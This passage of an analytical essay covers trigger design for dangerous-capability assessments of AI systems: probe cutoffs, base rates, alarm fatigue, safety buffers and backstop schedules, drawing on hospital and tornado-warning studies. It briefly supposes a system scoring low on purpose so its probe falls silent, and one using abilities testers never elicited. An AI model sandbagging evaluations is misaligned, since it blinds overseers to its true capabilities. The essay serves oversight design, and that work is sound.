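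The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. In the example, the formula counts the benefit of a true alarm as 47 times the harm of a false one, which supports a low cutoff. But the system is 199 times as likely to be below the threshold as above it, which more than offsets that benefit. Aircraft inspectors face the same conflict. A missed crack could kill everyone on board, which is a reason for a low cutoff, but cracks are so rare that a low cutoff could ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

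The developer will know the crossing rate only roughly, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a few does limited damage. Suppose the developer uses a cutoff of 57 when the true chance of a crossing is 2% instead of 0.5%. It would gain about $518,000 that month, against $565,000 with the best cutoff, a loss of 8%. If the true chance were 0.1%, it would lose about $11,000.

### Why most alarms are false

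Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook the rarity of the disease when they judge such a result, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

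Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that records 100,000 events a day, of which two are attacks. Even if the software catches every attack, it can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expects that by then nobody will care about them. Catching more attacks hardly raises that percentage, since nearly all the alarms come from harmless events. Several of the detection systems he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

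In the worked example, 4.3% of alarms are real, which is not much better than this 2%. To make half of its alarms real while keeping the hit rate at 0.9, the company would have to cut the probe's false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.45%. By the cost calculation, this isn't necessary, since an alarm that is usually false can still be worth following up. But Axelsson objects that people may stop responding to such alarms. He thinks most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.

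That claim is based on studies of power stations, factories and ships. Axelsson says nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff. The cost calculation assumes that the staff assess the system equally well after every alarm, no matter how many earlier ones were false. Evidence from other fields gives some idea of whether they would.

### Hospital alarms

Hospital intensive care units are the best-documented case of too many alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Many appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. The researchers calculated that this was 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

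Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the patients' other readings and records, and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The researchers blamed badly chosen settings, faulty detection and the patients' own conditions, so better cutoffs could have prevented some of the alarms.

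*Alarm fatigue* is the loss of responsiveness that comes from hearing too many alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, nurses sometimes ignore alarms or wrongly switch them off.

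These studies show that false alarms are very common and that staff sometimes miss real ones, but not how much attention falls with each additional alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports a lack of evidence on the size of the effect and no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The nurses most tired of alarms might also have cut their hours.

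### Experiments and tornado warnings

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) summarises laboratory experiments by the psychologist James Bliss, who found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. If assessment staff behaved this way and knew that only 4.3% of alarms were real, they would take very few of them seriously. A trigger fixed in advance obliges the developer to run the assessment, so staff could not ignore an alarm as a laboratory participant can, but they could still choose how hard to work on the assessment.

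Tornado warnings provide evidence from real emergencies, and about three in four US warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US areas with different shares of false warnings between 1986 and 2004. It controlled for other influences on casualties, such as tornado strength and how early the warning came. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. We would expect this pattern if people had stopped taking shelter because earlier warnings were false. But the study had no data on whether people took shelter, and the areas may have differed in ways it did not measure.

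Later researchers asked people what they had done, with mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. The actual share of false warnings in a county predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Loss of trust therefore doesn't easily explain the result, since people would presumably need to notice false alarms before they stopped trusting the warnings.

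Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that neither the county's share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more inclined to act, perhaps because they paid closer attention to the weather. Lim and colleagues also had little chance to compare good warning systems with bad ones, because on average 87% to 88% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false.

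The casualty study measured the outcome that matters but had to infer the behaviour behind it, while the surveys relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. Together they make it plausible that false alarms reduce the response to later alarms, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

Tornado forecasters have acted on the concern about false alarms anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they adopted "a higher threshold for warning", although their skill had not changed. They gave fewer false alarms and missed more tornadoes, as signal detection theory predicts. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and late warnings affect casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other.

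### Would an assessment team tire of alarms?

| Setting | Number of alarms | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (Drew and colleagues) | 187 audible alarms per bed per day | 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms checked |
| Imagined computer network (Axelsson) | about 100 a day | 98% |
| Monthly probe with a cutoff of 50 | about 1.2 a year | 96% |

If fatigue comes from the number of alarms, the worked example should produce almost no fatigue. A nurse may hear more alarms in an hour than the company would get from one system in five years. The nurse also has to interrupt other urgent work to respond, while the assessment team has time to plan and its main job is the assessment.

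But if fatigue comes from the share of alarms that are false, the team is worse off than the nurse. With a cutoff of 50, a team monitoring one system would see a real alarm about once in 18 years. Some staff would never see one during their time at the company. They would have little reason to expect the next assessment to find anything, and managers who had paid for a dozen fruitless ones might ask for a cheaper version.

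A large developer with ten learning systems and four capability thresholds for each would get 48 false alarms a year from the same probe, nearly one a week. If each assessment took two weeks, two teams would be busy almost all year. Alarms in intensive care are still far more frequent than this, but the developer's staff might well begin to treat assessments as routine.

Fatigue would probably lead the staff to spend less time on elicitation, lowering the assessment's hit rate, rather than make the company ignore an alarm altogether. In the example, following up the probe's alarms is no longer worthwhile once that hit rate falls from 0.8 to about 0.38. That is roughly the hit rate if the staff worked normally on half of the assessments and made only a token effort on the other half. Fatigue could also slow the staff down. If the hit rate stayed at 0.8, following up the alarms would remain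 worthwhile until assessments took about 2.4 months longer.

The largest effect in the tornado study was a rise of about a third in injuries, whereas the assessment's hit rate would have to fall by more than half before the alarms stopped being worthwhile. These quantities aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the alarms would still be worth having under moderate fatigue. The margin is smaller if fatigue spreads to the scheduled assessments. If their hit rate fell from 0.8 to 0.7 and they were the only way to find a crossing, the average delay would grow by about a month, at a cost of $54,000 a month. That would cancel most of the $85,000 gained from the alarms. The probe would find some of those crossings first, so the real cost would be lower.

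A developer can check for fatigue by occasionally giving the team a system that it knows has a hidden ability, without telling them which system it is. If the team finds the ability less often over time, false alarms are probably making them less careful. These exercises would also give the team some successes between real threshold crossings.

### A second cheap check

The company can reduce false alarms without losing many real ones by checking each alarm before it orders a full assessment. Suppose it has a second automated test that costs $20,000, has the same error rates as the first, and makes errors independently of it. The company runs this test only after the first gives an alarm, and orders an assessment only if the second also gives one.

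Of the 10,000 systems in the earlier table, about 41 that have crossed and 100 that haven't would set off both tests. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 4.3% to 29%, and the number of assessments would fall from 1,040 to 140. The second test would miss one in ten real alarms, but the net gain would rise from $85,000 to $134,000 a month. At this price, the company could also use the second test on any score of 48 or more, including scores too low to justify a full assessment on their own.

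This depends on the tests making different mistakes. If a system gets a high score on the first test because its training data contained the answers, a second test with similar questions would probably raise the same false alarm. The second test should use other tasks or another method, such as having an expert read some of the system's attempts.

Even two independent tests may not be enough to confirm a very rare danger. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for HIV screening at a company where about three in 1,000 employees were infected. Laboratories followed a positive result with a more expensive confirmatory test, but an employee who tested positive on both still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

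The second test also takes time. Each day of waiting after the first alarm adds about $14,000 in expected harm, so a check that takes two or three days is still worthwhile. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, as a middle way between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. In the example, the company could wait for the next monthly probe and order an assessment if that also gave an alarm. The gain would be about $104,000, which is more than from assessing after every alarm but less than from a quick second test, because any crossing does another $10 million of harm during the wait.

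### Matching the response to the signal

A probe can also have several cutoffs, with a stronger response at each. American law schools similarly use two cutoffs on a score that combines college grades and an entrance test. They normally admit applicants above the higher cutoff and reject those below the lower one, and the admissions committee spends most of its effort on the applications in between.

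In the example, a full assessment is the best response only while the chance of a crossing is between 2.1% and 31%, which corresponds to scores from 57 to 71 on the invented probe. At 72 or above, the company should add safeguards without waiting for an assessment. A system below the threshold would score that high in only about one month in 850, whereas nearly a third of systems that had crossed would do so. This additional cutoff would raise the net gain by about $10,000 a month and protect users during the two weeks or more that an assessment takes.

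The response to an alarm can be narrower as well as milder. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when each warning covered whole counties. It values that time at $2.7 billion a year. Warnings that cover only the storm's path disturb fewer people. Similarly, a developer whose cyber probe gives an alarm could assess only cyber abilities, unless it had reason to think others had improved too. If this halved the cost of the assessment, the cost of a false alarm in the example would fall from $0.75 million to $0.5 million, and the company could justify a lower cutoff.

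### Limiting the number of alarms

Some developers may prefer to decide how many false alarms their staff can handle and catch as many crossings as possible within that limit. Swets and colleagues describe this as a suitable goal when people can say what false-alarm rate they would tolerate but can't put a price on each mistake. With a cutoff of 60, the invented probe would give about one false alarm per system every four years, and the net gain would be only $4,000 a month below the maximum. A limit of one false alarm per decade would require a cutoff of 64. The gain would be $94,000 a month instead of $111,000, and the probe would catch only 56% of crossings.

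The developer should apply the limit by choosing the cutoff in advance, not by ignoring alarms once the year's quota is used up, because those later alarms are the most likely to be real. With a cutoff of 57, a system that stays below the threshold has less than a 1% chance of setting off three or more alarms in a year, if the errors are independent. Three alarms would therefore be strong evidence that the system had crossed the threshold or that the probe had a recurring fault. If full assessments after the first two alarms found nothing, the third assessment should use a different method, because the same method might miss the same ability again.

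## Safety buffers below the threshold

If a developer acts only once an assessment shows that a system has already crossed a capability threshold, the system stays in use without adequate safeguards while the developer installs them. To avoid this, the developer can act while the system is still below the threshold. The *action line* is the level below the threshold at which the developer must act, and the *safety buffer* is the distance between the action line and the threshold. In the examples below, the developer starts to install stronger safeguards as soon as an assessment puts the system at or above the action line.

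Measuring the width of the buffer requires a scale of ability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers, provides one for cyber attacks. It sets the threshold at solving, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A system that can only do this for four-hour challenges is one doubling below the threshold, and one that can only do it for two-hour challenges is two doublings below. METR does not present the eight-hour figure as its own recommendation.

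### What the buffer has to cover

Shah and colleagues say buffers are needed because developers can't run their evaluations constantly, and a system's growing abilities must not pass the threshold between tests. A system that scores just below the action line today won't be checked again until the next assessment, so the buffer needs room for a whole interval's growth. It also needs room for growth during the response time, because the system keeps improving while staff install the safeguards.

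The assessment can also be wrong, because a system may have a bad run and score below its true level. Even without bad luck, a test gives only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation this way, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that safeguards must cover more ability than a test has shown, but that nobody can be certain how much more.

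Learning makes the elicitation problem worse. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt. A system with stored memory could then keep what it learned.

Adding the four parts gives the width of the buffer in doublings:

buffer = *I*/*d* + *R*/*d* + *m* + *e*

Here *I* is the number of months between assessments, *R* is the number of months needed to install safeguards, and *d* is the number of months ability takes to double. The margin for measurement error is *m*, and the margin for weak elicitation is *e*.

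### A worked buffer

Suppose ability doubles every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both found that the length of task the best AI models can complete was doubling at about that rate. Those estimates compare one model with the next and don't show how fast a single system improves through use, so four months is only a stand-in for that rate.

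The other figures are invented. The company assesses the system every six months and needs one month to respond. Its measurements have a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, and it wants only one assessment in twenty to understate the system's ability by more than the margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, the margin must be 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.66 doublings. The company also assumes that a determined attacker could get about 1.4 times as much out of the system as its testers can, which is half a doubling.

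| Part of the buffer | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Growth in the six months before the next assessment | 1.50 |
| Growth in the month it takes to install safeguards | 0.25 |
| Measurement error | 0.66 |
| Weak elicitation | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.91 |

A system 2.91 doublings below the threshold has 13% of the threshold ability. If the threshold is completing eight-hour hacking challenges, the company has to act when the system can complete challenges of about 64 minutes.

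That is less premature than it looks, because the typical system passes the action line midway between two assessments and has already grown for three months when the company finds out. On average, the safeguards would be ready about 5.6 months before the system crosses the threshold. Three of those months arise because the buffer allows for a full six months of growth before detection, while the typical system grows for only three. The rest is the margin for measurement error, which is usually not needed.

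### When the sum is too wide or too narrow

Adding the parts assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the testers always fall short by about half a doubling, the company must add the full 0.5. But if the 0.5 is also a margin against bad luck, a large measurement error and a large elicitation gap are unlikely to occur in the same assessment. The usual way to combine independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 0.83 instead of 1.16. The buffer then falls to 2.58 doublings, and the action line rises to about one sixth of the threshold.

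The sum can also be far too small, most obviously in the elicitation part. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case involving GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models. In the first published test, it exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave it better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A margin of 1.4 looks small next to that fourteenfold gain, although the margin applies to task length and the gain to the share of flaws exploited. Such large gaps should be rarer now that testers routinely supply tools of this kind. By December 2025, seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared included plans to elicit a model's full ability.

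How much margin to leave for abilities that testers fail to elicit depends on who might use them. Shah and colleagues think that testers who tried to outdo any likely attacker would probably be too cautious, but they leave open how much effort is right. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, only the abilities that people can elicit matter. A system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found, so a threshold for that danger needs a wider margin.

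The company could also estimate the margin from its own records. For each past version, it would compare the score in the original assessment with the best score anyone later got from that version. If one version in twenty later scored more than two doublings above its original assessment, a margin of half a doubling would be too small.

A single event could also make several parts of the buffer too small. A new training technique could speed up the growth of the system's abilities and give attackers a better way to draw them out. An incident in a cyber evaluation could delay the next assessment and take up the staff who would have installed the safeguards. Independent errors justify a buffer smaller than the sum of its parts, but errors with a common cause don't. The company may need more than the sum if one event could make several parts larger than it assumed.

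### Testing more often instead

If the company tests the system every month, the growth between tests falls from 1.5 doublings to 0.25. The buffer shrinks to 1.66 doublings, and the action line rises to a little under one third of the threshold. So as long as growth is smooth, the company can either test more often or keep a wider buffer.

| Months between tests | Buffer in doublings | Action line as a share of the threshold | Action line if the threshold is eight hours | Average time from safeguards to crossing |
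|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.41 | 5% | 23 minutes | 8.6 months |
| 6 | 2.91 | 13% | 64 minutes | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 2.16 | 22% | 1.8 hours | 4.1 months |
| 1 | 1.66 | 32% | 2.5 hours | 3.1 months |

Even with continuous testing, the company would need a buffer of 1.41 doublings, because it would still take a month to respond and could still misjudge the system.

Monthly tests may also allow a smaller margin for measurement error. A system that scores below the action line only because of an error would need another such error to score below it a month later, when it is slightly more capable. If the errors are independent, a margin of 0.32 doublings gives the same one-in-twenty protection as 0.66 does with half-yearly tests, and the action line rises to 40% of the threshold. This benefit disappears if the same errors recur from one test to the next.

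At the worked example's price of $0.5 million per assessment, monthly full assessments would cost $5 million a year more than half-yearly ones, but the company could install its safeguards about two and a half months later. That delay would offset even one year of the extra testing cost only if the safeguards cost more than $2 million a month, so the wide buffer is often cheaper.

A cheap monthly probe could let the company place its action line closer to the threshold. Suppose the probe's measurement error is twice that of the full assessment, and that a two-week full assessment follows whenever the probe puts the system above the line. The line would then be 2.45 doublings below the threshold, compared with 2.91. But probes usually involve less elicitation. If weaker elicitation and larger errors together added more than about 1.1 doublings to the margins, the company could place its action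 line just as high by running a full assessment every six months.

Frequent tests also protect the company better if it has misjudged the growth rate. Suppose ability actually doubles every two months. With half-yearly assessments, the system would grow by 3.5 doublings between one assessment and the end of the response to the next. That is more than the whole buffer, so the system could cross the threshold before the safeguards were ready, even if every measurement were perfect. With monthly tests, it would grow by one doubling, which fits within the buffer of 1.66 doublings but leaves too little room for the full error margins.

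### What the margin does to each kind of mistake

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts have a standard way to set the part of the buffer that allows for measurement error. If a bolt may be at most 10 millimetres wide and the gauge is slightly unreliable, a reading of 9.99 doesn't show that the bolt is acceptable. JCGM 106:2012, an international measurement guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes the solution. The inspector sets a stricter limit for the reading than for the bolt itself, and the gap between the two limits is called a guard band. A common width is two standard deviations of the measurement error.

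A wider guard band makes it less likely that a bad bolt passes (wrongful acceptance) but more likely that a good one fails (wrongful rejection). For an AI system, acceptance means leaving it in use without further safeguards. The table uses the worked example's standard deviation of 0.4 doublings and ignores growth and elicitation.

| Guard band in doublings | Chance of accepting a system exactly at the threshold | Chance of rejecting a system with half the threshold ability |
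|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 7% |
| 0.66 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 31% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 69% |

With no guard band, a system exactly at the threshold has an even chance of passing. A band of 1.2 doublings almost rules out such a pass, but the developer would then add safeguards to most systems with only half the threshold ability.

The best width for the guard band depends on the costs of the two mistakes, as does the best cutoff for a warning signal. In the worked example, safeguards are worth adding without a further test when the chance that the system has crossed the threshold is above 10%. If all levels of ability near the threshold were equally likely before the measurement, a reading 0.51 doublings below the threshold would imply a 10% chance, so the guard band should be 0.51 doublings wide. The margin of 0.66 doublings corresponds to a 5% chance, which is the right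 cutoff if a missed crossing costs $100 million instead of $50 million.

A better measurement reduces both mistakes. If the company averages four independent runs, the standard deviation halves to 0.2 doublings. A guard band of 0.33 doublings then gives the same 5% chance of accepting a system at the threshold. The chance of rejecting a system with half the threshold ability drops from 20% to less than 0.1%.

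No guard band of this kind covers weak elicitation, because averaging more runs with the same tools reproduces the same shortfall.

### The buffers that developers and the EU use

Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers set their buffers in effective compute or in months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a better training method counts as extra computing power. The developer then picks test scores that indicate a system is one buffer away from the threshold.

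Neither effective compute nor months is an ideal unit for measuring the buffer of a system that keeps learning. Stored memory can add abilities without training, and a buffer in effective compute would not count them. A buffer in months is easy to understand, but its length depends on how fast ability grows. The buffer of 2.91 doublings in the worked example lasts 11.6 months if ability doubles every four months, but 5.8 months if it doubles every two.

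Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its "critical capability levels", the company's main capability thresholds. These alert thresholds are meant to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next full round of assessment. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan, which usually centres on adding safeguards.

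The stated purpose of the alert threshold is to cover growth between assessments, which is the largest part of the buffer in the worked example. Google DeepMind deals with elicitation separately by trying to test models with the tools and computing power that users are likely to give them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any outside group to put in much more effort than its own staff. To judge whether a model is near the AI research thresholds, it may use evidence of how much the model speeds up the company's own work. The elicitation margin could reasonably be smaller for these thresholds.

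The framework gives no width for the buffer, so outsiders can't tell whether "marginally earlier" means a tenth of a doubling or three doublings. If progress speeds up and the buffer is no longer adequate, the framework lets Google DeepMind either run its early-warning tests more often or move the alert thresholds, which makes more frequent testing a substitute for a wider buffer.

The European Union's rules ask for a broader margin. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its Measure 4.1, a signatory defines measurable levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that takes three kinds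 of uncertainty into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in ability after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that may not work, for example because users get around them

Growth, measurement error and elicitation all appear in this list. The worked buffer makes no allowance for safeguards that fail, since it assumes a system is safe once safeguards are in place. Measure 4.1 does not mention the time needed to install safeguards, but Measure 4.2 partly makes up for this. If a signatory can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going any further with the model.

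The Code calls only for an "appropriate" margin and sets no figure. METR's specimen policy, which shows how a developer might write this commitment, closely follows the Code's wording and also gives no figure. Two companies could therefore adopt the same sentence while one sets its action line at a tenth of the threshold and the other at nine-tenths. But signatories must report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An official who received the four parts as separate numbers could check each one, for instance by comparing the assumed growth with the developer's latest test scores.

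### If ability jumps

A buffer works only if the system spends some time inside it, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on this. They argue that weaker, related abilities would have to appear long enough before the dangerous ones for a test to fall in between. The gap might be smaller than expected, or a breakthrough in training or a better elicitation method might produce both kinds of ability at once.

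Shah and colleagues are more confident. They assume that general ability won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They accept that progress could become very fast in calendar time, so their assumption supports a buffer measured in effective compute better than one measured in months. The assumption also covers only general ability, and a hazardous skill can be narrow. In the SEAL experiment, brief training enabled a model to solve hand-picked puzzles on which the unadapted model had scored zero.

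Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, thorough tests after training could catch a sudden new ability before the developer releases the model. That can work for a system retrained in batches, but if a system learns through stored memory, customers are already using it when the new ability appears.

To estimate how much a buffer helps, suppose a discovery could at any time multiply the system's ability by sixteen, or four doublings. At the usual growth rate, the system comes within four doublings of the threshold 16 months before it would cross it without the discovery. Such a discovery during those 16 months would take the system past the threshold, leaving the company unprotected if it has not yet installed the safeguards.

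| Tests and buffer | Months in which a jump would find the system unprotected | Average months from the jump until safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, 2.91 doublings | 10.4 | 4 |
| Every month, 1.66 doublings | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Every month, 2.91 doublings | 7.9 | 1.5 |

A company that switches to monthly tests and narrows its buffer to match installs the safeguards later, so it is exposed to such a jump for longer, but it also discovers the jump sooner. With delay harm of $10 million a month, an unprotected jump would cause about $15 million of harm instead of $40 million, so the total expected harm from jumps is still less than half as large. Testing monthly while keeping the wide buffer would reduce it further. If jumps are a serious possibility, the company should therefore not raise its action line so far that it uses up the whole benefit of frequent tests.

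### If the alarm never stops

A wide buffer can also start below the previous threshold. METR's sample policy has a second cyber threshold at 40-hour challenges, 2.3 doublings above the first at eight hours. With the buffer from the worked example, the action line for the second threshold is at 5.3 hours, so the developer would have to act on it before the system reached the first. If further thresholds followed at the same spacing, the system would always be inside a buffer. With monthly tests, the second action line would be at 12.7 hours, and the developer would have about two and a half months between crossing the first threshold and having to act on the second.

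Something similar is already happening with leading models, though because of uncertain tests as well as wide margins. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the model Google announced at the end of September 2026, Zvi observes that Google, in its summary of the safety assessment, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Anthropic had reported the same difficulty with its models earlier in the year.

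A permanent alarm can be justified. If a system really is less than a year from a threshold and safeguards impose fairly little burden, the developer should install them and keep them. The burden is greater when safeguards restrict beneficial uses or slow development, which Shah and colleagues warn they often do.

A developer can reduce that burden by matching its response to how far the system is below the threshold. The worked buffer allowed one month to install safeguards, which is realistic only if the developer has already built them. If building them takes six months, the developer needs a second, lower line for starting the work. With half-yearly tests, that line would be 4.2 doublings below the threshold, or about one eighteenth of it. At the lower line, staff would only prepare the safeguards, and users would notice nothing until the system reached the higher line. Google DeepMind's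 framework uses another kind of graded response, called "tracked capability levels", which it added in April 2026. These are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, at which the company applies proportionate safeguards.

A developer can also move the action line. Google DeepMind's response plan may include updating an alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. This is sensible when the old line was too low, but a developer under commercial pressure could raise the line every time a system reached it, until no buffer remained. To prevent that, the developer could commit in advance to raising the line only when one of the buffer's four parts shrinks. In the worked example, moving from half-yearly to quarterly assessments would justify raising it by 0.75 doublings, and having the safeguards ready to switch on at once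 would justify another 0.25.

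## Combining calendar and event triggers

The company in the worked example can order a full assessment when six months have passed since the last one or when its monthly probe raises an alarm. Using only one of these triggers is not enough, because a schedule doesn't respond to warning signs and a probe may miss some kinds of threshold crossing. The usual way to combine them is to run the assessment at whichever comes first, just as a car is due for servicing after a year or a certain number of miles.

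### Whichever comes first

Under this rule, a full assessment is due when an event such as an alarm occurs or when the backstop interval ends, whichever comes first. Each full assessment normally restarts the interval. A system that stays below the threshold then gets more assessments than the schedule alone would require, because false alarms trigger some of them early.

Let *a* be the rate of false alarms per month and *T* the backstop interval in months. The chance that no false alarm has come by time *t* is exp(−*at*). The mean gap between assessments is the area under that curve from zero to *T*:

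mean gap = (1 − exp(−*aT*))/*a*

With *a* at 0.1 and *T* at six months, the mean gap is 4.5 months, which makes about 2.7 assessments a year. (The formula lets alarms arrive at any moment. Counting the monthly probes one by one gives a gap of 4.7 months, which is close enough.)

To compare costs over a year, we assume full assessments are perfect and leave out the price of the probe. A system below the threshold has about a 6% chance of crossing it during the year, so each month of average delay adds $0.6 million to expected harm.

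| | Full assessments a year | Cost of assessments | Average delay | Expected delay harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 2 | $1.0 million | 3 months | $1.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Every six months or after an alarm | 2.7 | $1.3 million | 0.6 months | $0.4 million | $1.7 million |

The average delay of 0.6 months includes half a month waiting for the next probe and about a tenth of a month from crossings that one probe misses and a later one catches. The probe saves $1.1 million a year, so the company could pay up to about $90,000 a month for it. To get the same average delay from a schedule alone, the company would have to run nearly ten full assessments a year, which would cost $4.9 million.

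### When the probe is blind

That saving depends on the probe's hit rate of 0.9. If the system learns a hazardous skill that none of the probe's tasks involves, the probe still gives an alarm in one month out of ten, but the alarms are unrelated to the crossing. The company finds the crossing at the next scheduled assessment or, by luck, after a false alarm. The average delay is 2.7 months, and the yearly cost is about $2.95 million, slightly more than with no probe. Randomly timed assessments are also less useful than regular ones. If the company had spaced the same 2.7 assessments evenly, the average delay would have been 2.3 months.

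A probe that stops raising alarms after a crossing does more damage. This could happen if the system began to score low on purpose. The average delay would then be 3.3 months and the yearly cost $3.3 million, because false alarms before the crossing would have restarted the countdown to the next scheduled assessment. In both cases, the backstop limits the delay to six months.

The next table shows how the length of the backstop interval affects the yearly cost, in millions of dollars.

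| Backstop interval | Probe works | Alarms are unrelated to crossings | Probe is silent after a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.95 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| None | 1.0 | 6.6 | No limit |

If the company could be certain that its probe worked, it would do best without a backstop. A six-month backstop protects against a probe that fails, and adds about $0.7 million a year in costs. Whether it is worth this depends on how likely the probe is to fail. If there is a 20% chance that the probe gives no signal after a crossing, six-month and twelve-month backstops both cost about $2.0 million a year on average. If the chance is higher, the six-month backstop costs less. A three-month backstop is hard to justify on these figures, since it costs $1 million a year more than a six-month one when the probe works and saves almost nothing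 when it doesn't.

This assumes that the full assessment can find skills the probe misses. If the company builds the assessment from harder versions of the probe's tasks, both may miss the same skill, in which case the backstop won't limit the delay in detecting it.

### What should restart the clock

The company could instead keep fixed dates, such as the first of January and July, and treat assessments after alarms as extras. It would run about 3.2 assessments a year instead of 2.7 and pay about $270,000 more. The extra tests would do little good if the probe worked, because it would already detect most crossings within a month.

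Restarting the clock also makes some false alarms cheaper. An unnecessary assessment in the fifth month replaces one the company would have paid for a month later, so it costs about $83,000, a sixth of the full price. One in the first month brings the next assessment forward by five months and costs about $420,000. A real alarm is worth about the same in either month, because the next probe or scheduled assessment would probably have found the crossing about a month later. The company can therefore use a lower cutoff as the scheduled date approaches. For the invented probe, the best cutoff would fall from about 60 in the first month to the low fifties in the fifth.

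But an assessment should restart the clock only for the abilities it covered, so each capability threshold should have its own clock. Suppose the company has four thresholds, each with its own monthly probe, and answers an alarm by assessing only that ability. If each of these narrow assessments restarted a single shared clock, a complete assessment would take place only after six months without an alarm from any probe. If each probe gave a false alarm in one month out of ten, that would take about two years on average. A noisy cyber probe could keep postponing the tests for biological weapons.

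Real assessments also miss some crossings, so a negative result shouldn't always delay the next assessment by a full six months. With the example's original error rates, the chance of a crossing after an alarm is 4.3%. A negative assessment lowers it to 0.9%, the same as the chance nearly two months after a perfect assessment. The company could allow for this by scheduling the next assessment in four months.

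The interval before the next scheduled assessment should start on the day the evaluators copied the system, not the day they signed the report, because a learning system can change during an assessment.

### Whichever comes last

Reliability engineers, who decide whether to replace machine parts by age or by amount of use, also study the opposite rule, "whichever comes last". Under this rule, the company in the example would run a full assessment only once both six months had passed and an alarm had sounded. A system below the threshold would get a full assessment every 11.5 months on average.

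If the probe works, this rule costs about $1.65 million a year, $50,000 less than "whichever comes first", because the saving on assessments slightly outweighs the harm from longer delays. If the alarms are unrelated to crossings, the cost rises to about $6.0 million, twice that of the other rule. If the probe stops raising alarms, the company may never find the crossing, which is too great a risk to take to save $50,000 a year.

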